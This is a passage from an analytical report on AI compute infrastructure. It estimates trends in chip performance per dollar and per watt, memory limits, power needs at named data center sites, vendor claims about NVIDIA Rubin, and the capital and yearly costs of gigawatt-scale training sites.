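Shorter number formats added a further large gain. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, so going from 32 bits to 8 should make a chip four times as fast. The H100 is about 30 times as fast at 8 bits as at 32, and the remaining factor of seven or eight comes from the chip's design.

Most of that factor comes from tensor cores, the circuits that multiply whole blocks of a matrix at once. They need fewer instructions and less temporary storage for each multiplication, and NVIDIA optimised the H100 for the formats they use. The H100 is an extreme case, but the accelerators in the 2023 study were still, on average, about 8 times faster at 16-bit arithmetic than at 32-bit, and about 13 times faster at 8-bit. At the usual rate of progress, 32-bit speed would have taken roughly seven to nine years to improve that much.

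Estimates of how fast chips improve without a change of number format vary, and the two given here don't account for price. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year. Epoch AI's introduction to its hardware database put growth in raw operations at about 20% a year, excluding gains from tensor cores and shorter formats.

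The gains from shorter number formats are unlikely to repeat. Common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). In its comparison, the H100 cost six times as much as the P100 and did 17 times as much computation per dollar, which implies about 100 times the speed. That ratio is consistent with comparing the P100's 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed. With both chips at 16 bits, the gain per dollar would be about half as large. Extending the 17-fold gain into the future therefore assumes that developers will halve the number of bits again.

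### Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic

In the 2023 study, Epoch AI found that memory capacity and memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor) doubled about every four years, while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years.

One reason for the lag is that moving data takes far more energy than computing with it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives a figure of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from memory outside the processor, compared with a few picojoules for an operation on the chip. These figures are for an older manufacturing process, but the gap has not narrowed as fast as the processor's circuits have improved.

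A formula called the roofline model shows when bandwidth sets the limit:

$$\text{achievable speed} = \min(P,\ B \times I)$$

SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 teraFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and its memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second. Dividing peak speed by bandwidth gives 591 operations per byte, so a task that does fewer operations for each byte the chip reads leaves arithmetic circuits idle.

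When a model writes text for one user, the chip reads each one-byte parameter and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. *I* is then 2 operations per byte, and the H100 can reach 6.7 teraFLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak. If the chip serves 100 users together, it does 100 times as much work with each parameter it reads, and the ceiling rises to 34%. The real figure is lower because the chip must also read the stored text of each user's conversation.

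Peak FLOP/s per dollar is a fair guide for pre-training, which processes many tokens for each parameter the chip reads and so is usually limited more by arithmetic than by memory bandwidth. It is a poor guide for serving users and for reinforcement learning, where chips spend most of their time generating text.

Memory bandwidth has recently kept up better with arithmetic speed. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives 8 terabytes per second for NVIDIA's Blackwell B200, 2.4 times the H100's figure. The B200's 4-bit speed of 9,000 teraFLOP/s implies about 4,500 at 8 bits, which is 2.3 times the H100's. Bandwidth and arithmetic speed at a fixed format therefore improved about equally between these two chips. But SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that the delay before data starts to arrive "has not improved at all" across generations, which limits how quickly a model can answer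 a single user.

Performance per dollar does not measure improvements in memory. The H200 is an H100 with more memory and 43% higher memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's spending-weighted series combines the two chips and uses the H100's specifications for both, so a buyer who paid more for the H200's memory appears to have gained nothing.

### An index for running models

*Inference Performance Index* (Li, November 2026) introduced a measure that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. It estimates how much work a chip can do when running AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps and so must keep long histories in memory.

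Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on these workloads. Its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. At $42,000 for a GB300 and $26,000 for an H100, the GB300 provides about 15 times as much capacity per dollar for agents and 1.55 times as much 8-bit speed per dollar. Much of the difference comes from outside the chip. GB300s in racks that closely link 72 GPUs have about 1.9 times the capacity per GPU of B300s in groups of eight, although both use the same silicon.

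The index comes from a model of the workload, but a measured benchmark gives a similar result. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* describes a test by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis that counted how many agents a system could support. The GB300 supported about 20 times as many as Hopper, the H100's generation.

Across all chips, agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit numbers grew 2.6-fold (Li, 2026, *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*). The larger figure is unsuitable for estimating pre-training capacity, because the H100's weakness in agentic work matters much less there. It is relevant to a country that mainly wants to serve models, or to a developer whose training is mostly reinforcement learning.

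### Peak speed and delivered speed

When a system runs models, its speed depends on how many requests it handles at once, so no single number describes what it delivers. Nexithon Technologies quotes a November 2026 test of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system by the benchmarking group MLCommons. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second in total, but each user got only 32 a second, and the first token could take more than nine seconds to arrive. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens a second and the total fell to 804. A vendor can quote the high total when a buyer needs the fast responses, which cost far more per token.

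Software and storage also change the result. In another test that Nexithon Technologies describes, the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran the same eight-GPU machine with and without a shared store for earlier context. The store raised output per GPU-hour 3.7 times, because without it 60% of the chips' prompt-reading work went to recomputing material they had already processed. WEKA sells such storage, so the test probably shows it in a good light. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a university benchmark that covers several makers' chips, notes more generally that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

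For training, a planner should check utilisation separately for each chip. If a new chip has twice the peak speed per dollar but reaches 30% utilisation where the old one reached 40%, it delivers 1.5 times the actual training speed per dollar.

### What buyers pay

Large buyers negotiate chip prices in private, so every price in these studies is an estimate. Epoch AI alone has used several for the H100. Its overview of AI chips gives a release price of $34,000. The spending-weighted study uses $30,000 for 2023, $28,000 for 2024 and $26,000 for 2025, and Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* assumes $25,000 throughout. At these prices, the example run's 146,000 chips would cost between $3.7 billion and $5.0 billion.

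These assumptions affect the trend as well as the cost. In the spending-weighted series, the H100's performance per dollar rises by a quarter between early 2023 and late 2025. The chip did not change, so the whole rise comes from the lower assumed price and inflation. Epoch AI gives every other chip one fixed price before adjusting for inflation, so it misses later discounts and price increases.

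Profit margins make comparisons between designers harder. NVIDIA and AMD sell to outside customers at prices that include their own profit. For Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own data centers, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. That figure leaves out any profit they make by renting the chips to customers.

Google's TPU v6e costs Google about $4,100 and has 0.93 times the H100's 8-bit speed, which works out to $4,400 per H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 comes to about $5,900 per H100e. An outside buyer pays $26,000 for an H100, which has the same peak speed. Some of that gap is NVIDIA's margin and some may be cheaper design. A government that has never designed a chip cannot buy at Google's cost, so it should base its estimates on a quoted sale or rental price.

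Google began selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026, and Epoch AI plans to switch to the average price that all customers pay. The switch will probably lower the TPU's recorded performance per dollar without any change in the hardware, so later comparisons will need to allow for it.

Sales restrictions also affect the average. The H20, a slower chip that NVIDIA made for China, provided about a third as much computing power per dollar as the H100 and accounted for a tenth of spending in late 2024. Leaving it out raises the average for that quarter from 1.29 to 1.40.

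Inflation is a smaller source of error. Epoch AI finds 45% growth a year in ordinary dollars and 49% in inflation-adjusted dollars. The adjusted rate is higher because a dollar was worth more in 2023 than in 2025, so adjustment makes the older chips look more expensive. The 2024 study adjusted with a data-industry price index and the 2026 study used consumer prices, so their rates are not strictly comparable. A planner who wants a budget in future dollars has to add expected inflation back.

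### Rubin and the cost of memory

Epoch AI's price series stops at the end of 2025, before Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. According to NVIDIA's specifications, a Rubin GPU is about 3.5 times as fast as a GB300 in 8-bit arithmetic, so it would offer more arithmetic per dollar than a GB300 at any price below about $147,000.

Staying on the trend requires a lower price. If 18 months separate the two chips, a Rubin GPU could cost no more than about $99,000 to sustain 30% annual growth in performance per dollar, or $89,000 to sustain 40%. The limit is much lower at 4-bit precision, where Rubin is only 2.3 times as fast as the GB300. To stay on the 49% trend that Epoch AI measured using the GB300's 4-bit speed, Rubin would have to cost less than about $54,000.

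Memory could push the price up. High-bandwidth memory is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and a shortage that began in 2025 should last until at least the end of 2027, according to an International Energy Agency analysis that Patel and Singh cite. In December 2025 an executive at the memory maker Micron called the mismatch between supply and demand the most significant in 25 years in the industry.

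It is still unclear whether this has slowed the trend. Epoch AI holds most chip prices fixed after launch, so its figures could not show a later increase. NVIDIA could also absorb some of the extra cost by accepting a lower margin. If more expensive memory added 10% to the price of a chip, it would cancel three to four months of progress at 40% a year, and a 50% increase would cancel more than a year.

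Other evidence from late 2026 concerns quantities. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter than in the second, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The average TPU it shipped was therefore about a fifth more powerful than in the previous quarter. Across the industry, new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, suggest that signs of a further slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations. Both findings fit the pattern of jumps and flat stretches in the spending data, but neither includes a price. Until estimates for Rubin appear, a planner can use a supplier's quotation for the chips and budget separately for memory.

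## Measuring how much power the chips need

The 146,000 H100s in the example run need about 200 MW of IT power. The same run on 58,000 GB300s, which came out three years later, needs 130 to 140 MW, or about a third less. If chips had improved by 40% a year, the usual estimate, the run would have needed almost two-thirds less. A planner who relied on that estimate would have ordered a grid connection about half the necessary size.

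### Trends for chips and for whole sites

Performance per watt is peak speed divided by power draw. Studies differ in which number format they use for the speed and in how much equipment they include in the power draw.

Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled every two years, based on their 16-bit speed on tensor cores. The H100's figure of 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt is its dense 16-bit speed divided by its rated 700 watts, so it excludes the power used by servers and cooling. Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study estimated a doubling every three years, but it used ordinary 32-bit speeds and so missed the gains from tensor cores.

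*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that 16-bit speed per watt of total facility power grew 34% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 43%. The estimate covers 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they opened. The interval includes Rahman's 40%, so the two estimates don't conflict.

| Hardware | Number format | Power counted | Growth per year |
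|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators, 2023 study | 32-bit | Chip | 26% |
| Leading GPUs and TPUs, 2024 study | 16-bit, tensor cores | Chip | 40% |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 16-bit | Whole facility | 34% |
| Most efficient scientific supercomputers, 2013–2023 | 64-bit | Whole computer | 31% |

The supercomputer study attributes almost all of the gain to better chips, but its method partly guarantees that result. Owners reported power for only 15% of the systems in the dataset. For the rest, the researchers multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.03 to cover other computing equipment, and then by an assumed PUE that fell from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025. Because the 2.03 multiplier was fixed, more efficient servers or networks could not affect the trend in these estimates.

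Power use rose despite these gains. The speed of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, and their power needs doubled every year, from 13 MW for the US government's Summit in January 2019 to about 300 MW for xAI's Colossus in March 2025.

All four trends predate the GB300, which falls well short of them if the number format stays the same. NVIDIA rates the GB300 at up to 1,400 watts, twice the H100's rating, and it is 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit numbers. Its 8-bit performance per watt is therefore only about 26% higher after three years, or 8% a year. If a developer moves from 8-bit training on H100s to 4-bit training on GB300s, performance per watt rises 3.8-fold. According to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, the company used its 4-bit format to pre-train Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, so 4-bit training is possible at large scale. A planner should count on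 the larger gain only if the developer has already trained successfully in 4 bits.

### From rated chip power to facility power

A chip's rated power, also called thermal design power or TDP, is the most it draws at full load. The power of the whole site is

$$P_{\text{facility}} = N \times \text{TDP} \times s \times i \times \text{PUE}$$

where *N* is the number of chips, *s* the server overhead and *i* the overhead for switches and other shared computing equipment. The table applies Epoch AI's multipliers for NVIDIA's GB200 systems to 100,000 GB300s.

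| Level | Calculation | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 × 1,400 W | 140 MW |
| Servers | × 1.53 | 214 MW |
| IT power | × 1.14 | 244 MW |
| Facility, peak PUE of 1.2 | × 1.2 | 293 MW |
| Facility, peak PUE of 1.4 | × 1.4 | 342 MW |

Figures from real sites are slightly lower. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page on SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, cites a stock-market filing that lists 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean server power, which works out to 200 MW per 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database, records that OpenAI's Abilene site added 100,800 GB300s and 206 MW of IT power in one step. At Meta's Aiken site, 58,300 GB300s account for 129 MW, or 221 MW per 100,000. A planner can reasonably expect 100,000 GB300s to need 205 to 245 MW of IT power.

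The grid connection has to cover the peak of 293 to 342 MW, but the electricity bill depends on average use. Epoch AI considers 60–80% of capacity typical, so a 342 MW site would draw 205 to 274 MW on average.

The overhead multiplier depends on the server, and published values can differ even for the same server. For NVIDIA's eight-GPU H100 server, the multiplier is 2.03 in the supercomputer study and 1.82 in Epoch AI's later documentation. For the example run's 146,000 H100s, these values give 207 and 186 MW of IT power, respectively. The multiplier for GB200 systems is 1.74.

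Product names cause larger errors. A GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs. Epoch AI has found that when people in the industry mention 50,000 GB200 chips, they usually mean 50,000 GPUs. Reading the number as superchips would double the power estimate.

NVIDIA's design figure for Rubin, 40,000 GPUs to a 100 MW site, also needs checking because it implies 2.5 kilowatts (kW) per GPU, less than the 3.4 kW that the table gives for a GB300 with cooling included. The 100 MW may exclude cooling, or the design may rely on limiting the chips' power. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* describes a system called DSX MaxLPS that manages power across GPUs and racks so that up to 40% more GPUs fit within the same supply. If the design figure assumes the full 40%, a site without the system would need 3.5 kW per GPU, and the 8,300 Rubin GPUs that could train a model of Grok 4's size would need 29 MW there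 instead of 21 MW.

### Kilowatts per H100-equivalent

Dividing a site's IT power by its H100-equivalents gives a quick way to compare sites with different chips, and to check an announced figure.

| Site | Main chips | IT power, MW | H100e | kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | H100 | 139 | 100,000 | 1.39 |
| Colossus 1, June 2026 | H100, H200, GB200 | 340 | 276,000 | 1.23 |
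| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Colossus 2 | GB200, GB300 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
| Abilene | Blackwell | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Lake Mariner | Google TPU v7 | 210 | 293,000 | 0.72 |

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* describes how the older Memphis site opened with H100s and later added newer chips. Colossus 2 needs about 40% less power than Colossus 1 did in 2024 for the same peak speed. That is an improvement of roughly 25% a year, slower than the trends for both chips and sites. The recent New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, needs almost as much power per H100e as the first H100 cluster. Huawei's Horinger site in China needs 2.1 kW per H100e, the most of any site in the table.

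Published figures for Colossus 2 differ because the site is still growing. Epoch AI's site page from August and its ranking from early November both give 946 MW, while its more recent directory gives 1,246 MW. The increase fits the building schedule, under which Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1,531 MW in early 2027. Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the newer Colossus 2 figure, that means a range of 890 to 1,740 MW, which includes the older figure.

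For many sites, the ratio also reflects Epoch AI's assumption about how much power each chip draws. When Epoch AI knows a site's power but not its chips, it infers the likely chip type and divides the power by the expected draw per chip to estimate how many there are. Colossus 2 offers better evidence because the filing gives both chip counts and power for its first two clusters. With Epoch AI's allowance for switches, the GB200 cluster needs 0.86 kW per H100e and the GB300 cluster 0.90, so the newer chip uses slightly more power for the same 8-bit speed. NVIDIA reports that GB300s trained up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200s in a standard test, and attributes this to 4-bit arithmetic, more memory and a higher power limit.

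Servers and networks seem to have improved about as much as the chips. From the first H100s at Colossus 1 to the GB300 cluster at Colossus 2, power per H100e fell by a factor of 1.54. The chips' ratings account for a factor of 1.26, which leaves 1.22 for the equipment around them. This split is rough because Epoch AI modelled part of the overhead at both sites. The supercomputer study's fixed multiplier would not have captured a gain of this kind in the surrounding equipment.

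### Vendor claims for Rubin

Published figures for Rubin's performance per megawatt range from 2 to 30 times Blackwell's. Most of them are for models answering users, so they are of little help in estimating how much power a training run needs.

*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports a 5.4-fold gain for Rubin. The figure comes from tests that the cloud company CoreWeave ran on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified the results independently. The rack served DeepSeek R1 in 4-bit numbers, with requests of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The paper's introduction presents 5.4 as the gain over the GB200, but its detailed comparison shows that it is the gain over the GB300 when each user receives 300 tokens a second, a speed the GB300 can barely manage and the GB200 can't reach. Up to 100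 tokens a second, Rubin's advantage is about twofold.

The ratio depends on speed because memory bandwidth limits a chip that serves few users at once. Rubin has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of the GB300, so its output falls less steeply as the required speed rises.

CoreWeave advertised a tenfold gain from the same tests. Its baseline was a GB200 running software from 2025, and the gain reaches tenfold only at around 150 tokens a second. NVIDIA's claim of a 30-fold gain applies to AI agents writing code with DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA measured it using SemiAnalysis's workload, but SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result.

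| Rubin's advantage | Compared with | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30× per MW | GB300 | Coding agents, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 10× per MW | GB200 with 2025 software | DeepSeek R1, about 150 tokens/s per user |
| 5.4× per MW | GB300 with 2026 software | DeepSeek R1, 300 tokens/s per user |
| About 4× per MW | GB300 with 2026 software | DeepSeek R1, 200 tokens/s per user |
| About 2× per MW | GB300 with 2026 software | DeepSeek R1, up to 100 tokens/s per user |
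| Up to 2×, speed only | Blackwell Ultra | Training |

The last row matters most for a training site. In November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reported that Rubin was up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra, the GB300's generation, in MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. On the same day, Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, announced a more than tenfold gain in throughput per watt for agents. The training result measures speed, so it still has to be divided by any increase in power per GPU to give the gain per watt. It is also well below the 3.5-fold difference in the chips' rated 8-bit speeds, although software for a new chip usually improves after launch.

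Gains measured across several generations can be even less useful. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* reports a millionfold improvement in inference per megawatt over six generations. At 40% a year, a gain that large would take 41 years.

### Measured efficiency

Efficiency gains are much smaller when the number format is held fixed. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists how many images a single chip processes per watt. On four image-recognition models in 8-bit numbers, the B200 did 1.2 to 1.4 times as much work per watt as the H100. The listed speeds and efficiencies imply that on one of these models the B200 drew 952 watts and the H100 drew 693, almost exactly its rated power. On a small driving-related model that processed one input at a time, the B200 was 11% less efficient than the H100, probably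 because the job was too small to use the larger chip fully.

Some chips draw much less than their rated power when generating text. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured several makers' accelerators and found that NVIDIA's GPUs used 45–60% of their rated power, or 315 to 420 watts for an H100. AMD's MI300 and the chips from Cerebras and SambaNova used 75–100% of theirs. Which system was most efficient depended on model size, text length and the number of requests processed together.

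Chips draw less power when generating text, but they can still use more energy per useful operation. If utilisation falls from 40% in pre-training to 10% in reinforcement learning while power falls by half, each useful operation takes twice as much energy. With half of the run's FLOP in reinforcement learning, a 100-day run would need 366,000 H100s and, at Colossus 1's ratio, about 510 MW of IT capacity, compared with about 200 MW for pre-training alone. The operator could recover some of that by capping the chips' power during reinforcement learning.

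Energy per token accounts for output, but it too varies with how a cluster is configured and used (Uptime Institute, *The problem with energy per token*, 2026). A buyer comparing two systems should ask how much energy each one used to complete the same training job in the same number format.

### How much improvement physics leaves

Physical limits on chip efficiency are unlikely to affect a site that opens this decade. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. They added up the energy a chip loses when transistors switch, when signals travel along wires and when current leaks through transistors that are off. Part of the calculation uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Their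 central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times what processors achieved at the time.

Starting from 2023, progress of 40% a year would reach that ceiling in about 16 years, and progress of 26% a year in about 23. The estimate of the ceiling combines several uncertain quantities and could be far off. Even if only a 20-fold improvement were possible, progress of 40% a year would not reach that limit until about 2032.

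The equipment around the chips has much less room to improve. By Epoch AI's multipliers, a facility draws 2.44 times as much power as its chips, so eliminating all the overhead would equal less than three years of chip progress at 40% a year. Moving to shorter number formats can't add much more either. Further gains will therefore depend mostly on chip design and manufacturing, which delivered gains of only 8% a year between the H100 and the GB300 when the number format is held constant.

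For a site opening within about two years, a planner should use the rated power of the rack they will buy. For later dates, 25–35% a year is a reasonable range for growth in peak 8-bit speed per watt of IT power, based on the improvement between the two Memphis sites and the longer trend for supercomputers. At those rates, chips that arrive three years after the GB300 would cut the example run's IT power from about 130 MW to between 55 and 70 MW.

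## Costing the whole site

The 58,000 GB300s for the example run cost about $2.5 billion. Servers, networking, buildings, cooling and a power supply roughly double that. Analysts usually quote the capital cost of a whole site per gigawatt (GW), and recent figures range from about $30 billion to $60 billion. Much of the disagreement arises because analysts mean different things by "gigawatt".

### One gigawatt, part by part

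Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. IT hardware accounts for $30 billion of this, and the other $14 billion covers electrical and cooling equipment, the building, construction labour and land.

Rack prices provide a check on the $30 billion figure. According to *GPU Cost per kW_IT*, a compilation of industry estimates, a large cloud company pays about $3.1 million for a GB200 rack, or $3.9 million with networking and storage, and each rack draws 120 kW. One gigawatt can power about 8,300 of these racks, which would cost $26 billion, or $32 billion with networking and storage.

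The brokerage Bernstein published a finer breakdown, which *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) summarises. The table applies Bernstein's percentages to its total of $35 billion.

| Part | Share | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | 13.7 |
| Electrical and mechanical systems, including cooling | about 33% | 11.5 |
| Networking | 13% | 4.6 |
| General-purpose processors | 3% | 1.1 |
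| Storage | 1–1.5% | 0.4 |
| Building and everything else (remainder) | about 10% | 3.7 |

NVIDIA's gross profit accounts for about 29% of the site's total cost, or $10 billion. Bernstein estimates that custom chips, which carry lower margins, would make the whole site about 19% cheaper.

Land is a small part of a site's cost almost everywhere. *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* (Tolomia, 2026) gives an average price of $244,000 an acre for US data center land in 2024, so 1,000 acres would cost about $244 million. In the most sought-after parts of Northern Virginia, the same acreage would cost $2–3 billion.

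### Why published totals differ

Epoch AI's $44 billion figure is for a site with a gigawatt of servers, which corresponds to 1.14 GW of IT power. The site therefore costs about $39 billion per gigawatt of IT power, close to the $38 billion in Epoch AI's later cost model. Epoch AI puts the cost per gigawatt of facility power closer to $30 billion.

Bernstein's $35 billion appears to be a cost per gigawatt of facility power, which would explain why it is a fifth lower than Epoch AI's $44 billion. Bernstein allows $5.9 million per GB200 rack, including the rack's share of the building, so $35 billion pays for about 5,900 racks. Dividing a gigawatt among them gives each 169 kW. A rack draws 120 kW, which leaves 49 kW for networking, cooling and losses. On the same basis, Bernstein's site is therefore slightly more expensive than Epoch AI's.

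NVIDIA's own figure in 2025 was $50–60 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein said NVIDIA had later, more expensive chips in mind, and estimates from 2026 support this. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the server maker Foxconn expects a gigawatt to hold up to 3,557 Rubin racks at about $9.1 million each. The racks account for $32 billion of the $47 billion, leaving about $15 billion for everything else. In October 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put a gigawatt at about $50 billion. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Huang meant a gigawatt of facility power.

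They also worked out the cost of a site that IREN, which builds data centers and rents out GPUs, is building for Microsoft. IREN is paying $5.8 billion for the servers in 200 MW of IT capacity, or $29 million per megawatt. The data center itself adds $14–16 million per megawatt.

The next table converts each estimate to IT power, on the assumption that a Rubin rack draws 220 kW (Loizeau 2026, *Building AI data centres at half the cost*) and that shared equipment adds 14%.

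| Estimate | Chips | Published cost per GW, $ billion | Power counted | Cost per GW of IT power, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Blackwell | 44 | Servers | 39 |
| Bernstein, 2025 | Blackwell | 35 | Facility | 43 |
| IREN's site for Microsoft | Not stated | 43–45 | IT | 43–45 |
| Foxconn, 2026 | Rubin | 47 | Facility | 53 |
| Huang, 2026 | Not stated | 50 | Facility | 56–60 |

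Bank of America estimated in October 2026 that data centers in general cost $49 million per megawatt and AI sites about $57 million, figures that Cape Fear Advisors also report. A planner can use $38–45 billion per gigawatt of IT power for Blackwell and $53–60 billion for Rubin.

A site that costs more per gigawatt can still cost less per unit of computing power. By Bernstein's figures, a GB200 site costs about $33,000 per H100e. By Foxconn's, a Rubin site costs about $21,000 per H100e, because each Rubin GPU has 3.5 times the rated 8-bit speed of a Blackwell GPU. The site for the example run would then cost about $3.0 billion with Rubin, compared with $5.1 billion for 135 MW of GB300s at Epoch AI's $38 million per megawatt. But if Rubin trains only twice as fast as the GB300, as in NVIDIA's first benchmark results, the run needs 29,000 Rubin GPUs and a $5.3 billion site, which is slightly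 more than the GB300 site would cost.

### How much building a training site needs

Published estimates differ on whether AI sites cost more or less to build than conventional ones. Tolomia gives $20 million or more per megawatt for buildings designed for AI and $10–12 million for standard ones, and attributes the difference to liquid cooling and denser racks. Loizeau finds that new AI cloud companies build at roughly half the cost per megawatt of conventional cloud facilities.

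Redundancy probably explains much of the gap. A conventional cloud site duplicates its power equipment and has enough generators to run everything through a blackout. A training run can restart from its last saved checkpoint, so an outage may waste only minutes of work, and a builder can limit backup power to storage, networking and control systems. Loizeau describes two further savings. Denser racks shrink the building, because 100 MW fits into fewer than 1,000 of them instead of 10,000. Liquid coolant also works at 30–45°C, warm enough in many climates for outdoor coolers to replace chillers. But an owner who later wants to use the site for services that cannot tolerate outages may have to add the missing backup equipment.

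Construction prices are rising, though some of the steep increases have little effect on the total. Tolomia cites a 77% increase in the unit cost of power transformers since 2019 and a forecast of another 20–30%. Transformers make up about 5% of Bernstein's budget, so a 30% increase would add about 1.5% to the cost of the site. The stated cost of an Oracle campus in Michigan rose far more, from $7 billion when it was announced in 2025 to $16 billion a year later. The developer did not explain the change, so the higher figure may cover a larger project or more equipment.

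### From purchase price to yearly cost

Servers wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings, so adding their prices together hides what a site costs to keep. The capital recovery factor (CRF) converts each purchase into an equal yearly payment, as in a mortgage:

$$\text{CRF} = \frac{r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n - 1}$$

Here *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return that lenders and investors require, and *n* is the life of the equipment in years. Multiplying the purchase price by the CRF gives the yearly payment that recovers the price, with that return, over *n* years.

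Epoch AI applied this method to a typical 1 GW site that a large US cloud company owns and fills with GB200s. The capital recovery factor (CRF) is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. The published results are consistent with a discount rate of about 9% and lifetimes of about five and a half years for servers and 13 or 14 years for buildings.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year, $ billion |
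|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $26 billion × 0.24 | 6.2 |
| Buildings, utility works and land | $12 billion × 0.13 | 1.6 |
| Electricity | see below | 0.6 |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and water | remainder | about 0.1 |
| Total | | 8.5 |

The breakdown is approximate. Rounding in the larger rows could easily double or erase the last item. Epoch AI counts the cost of land separately because land does not wear out.

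How long the servers last affects the total annual cost far more than any running cost does. Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion a year if they last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

A Rubin site costs more, at $11 billion a year per gigawatt of facility power. Foxconn's prices and the same recovery factors give $7.8 billion a year for the racks and $1.9 billion for the rest of the site. Foxconn's electricity bill adds about $1.3 billion.

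### Why cheap electricity changes little

Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.14, average use of 71% of capacity and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. One gigawatt is a million kilowatts and a year has 8,760 hours, so the bill is

$$10^6 \times 1.14 \times 0.71 \times 8{,}760 \times \$0.0834 \approx \$0.59 \text{ billion}$$

That is 7% of the yearly cost. Bernstein's estimate of the electricity bill, $1.3 billion, is more than twice as high because Bernstein assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a full gigawatt of demand all year. Even that is only 12% of the yearly cost of the Rubin site.

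The table compares electricity with other changes to Epoch AI's 1 GW site.

| Change | Effect on yearly cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Electricity at half the price | −0.3 |
| Free electricity | −0.6 |
| Electricity at 15 cents | +0.5 |
| Servers and networking 10% cheaper | −0.6 |
| Discount rate of 7% instead of 9% | −0.5 |
| Buildings and utility works at half the cost | −0.8 |
| Equipment life of seven years | −1.5 |
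| Equipment life of three years | +4.5 |

A 10% discount on hardware saves as much as free electricity would. Cheaper capital saves nearly as much, and buyers pay different rates. IREN borrowed at about 7% for its Microsoft contract and 9% for equipment that serves less creditworthy customers, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A government that can borrow cheaply may therefore save more through low interest rates than through cheap electricity.

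Electricity prices differ between countries, but a developer has good reason to pay a high price for power that is available now. If a finished 1 GW site waits one month for its grid connection, the capital charges come to $0.65 billion, more than the site's electricity costs in a year.

### How long chips keep their value

Companies depreciate servers in their accounts, spreading the cost over an assumed life. Assuming a longer life lowers the yearly charge and raises reported profit. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who bet against US mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused NVIDIA's customers of assuming lives that were too long. A post on the blog DSHR (2025) made the same complaint and noted that the largest buyers had been lengthening their servers' assumed lives. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* cites a warning from *The Economist* that the big technology companies could lose $2–4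 trillion in market value if server lives fell to one or two years.

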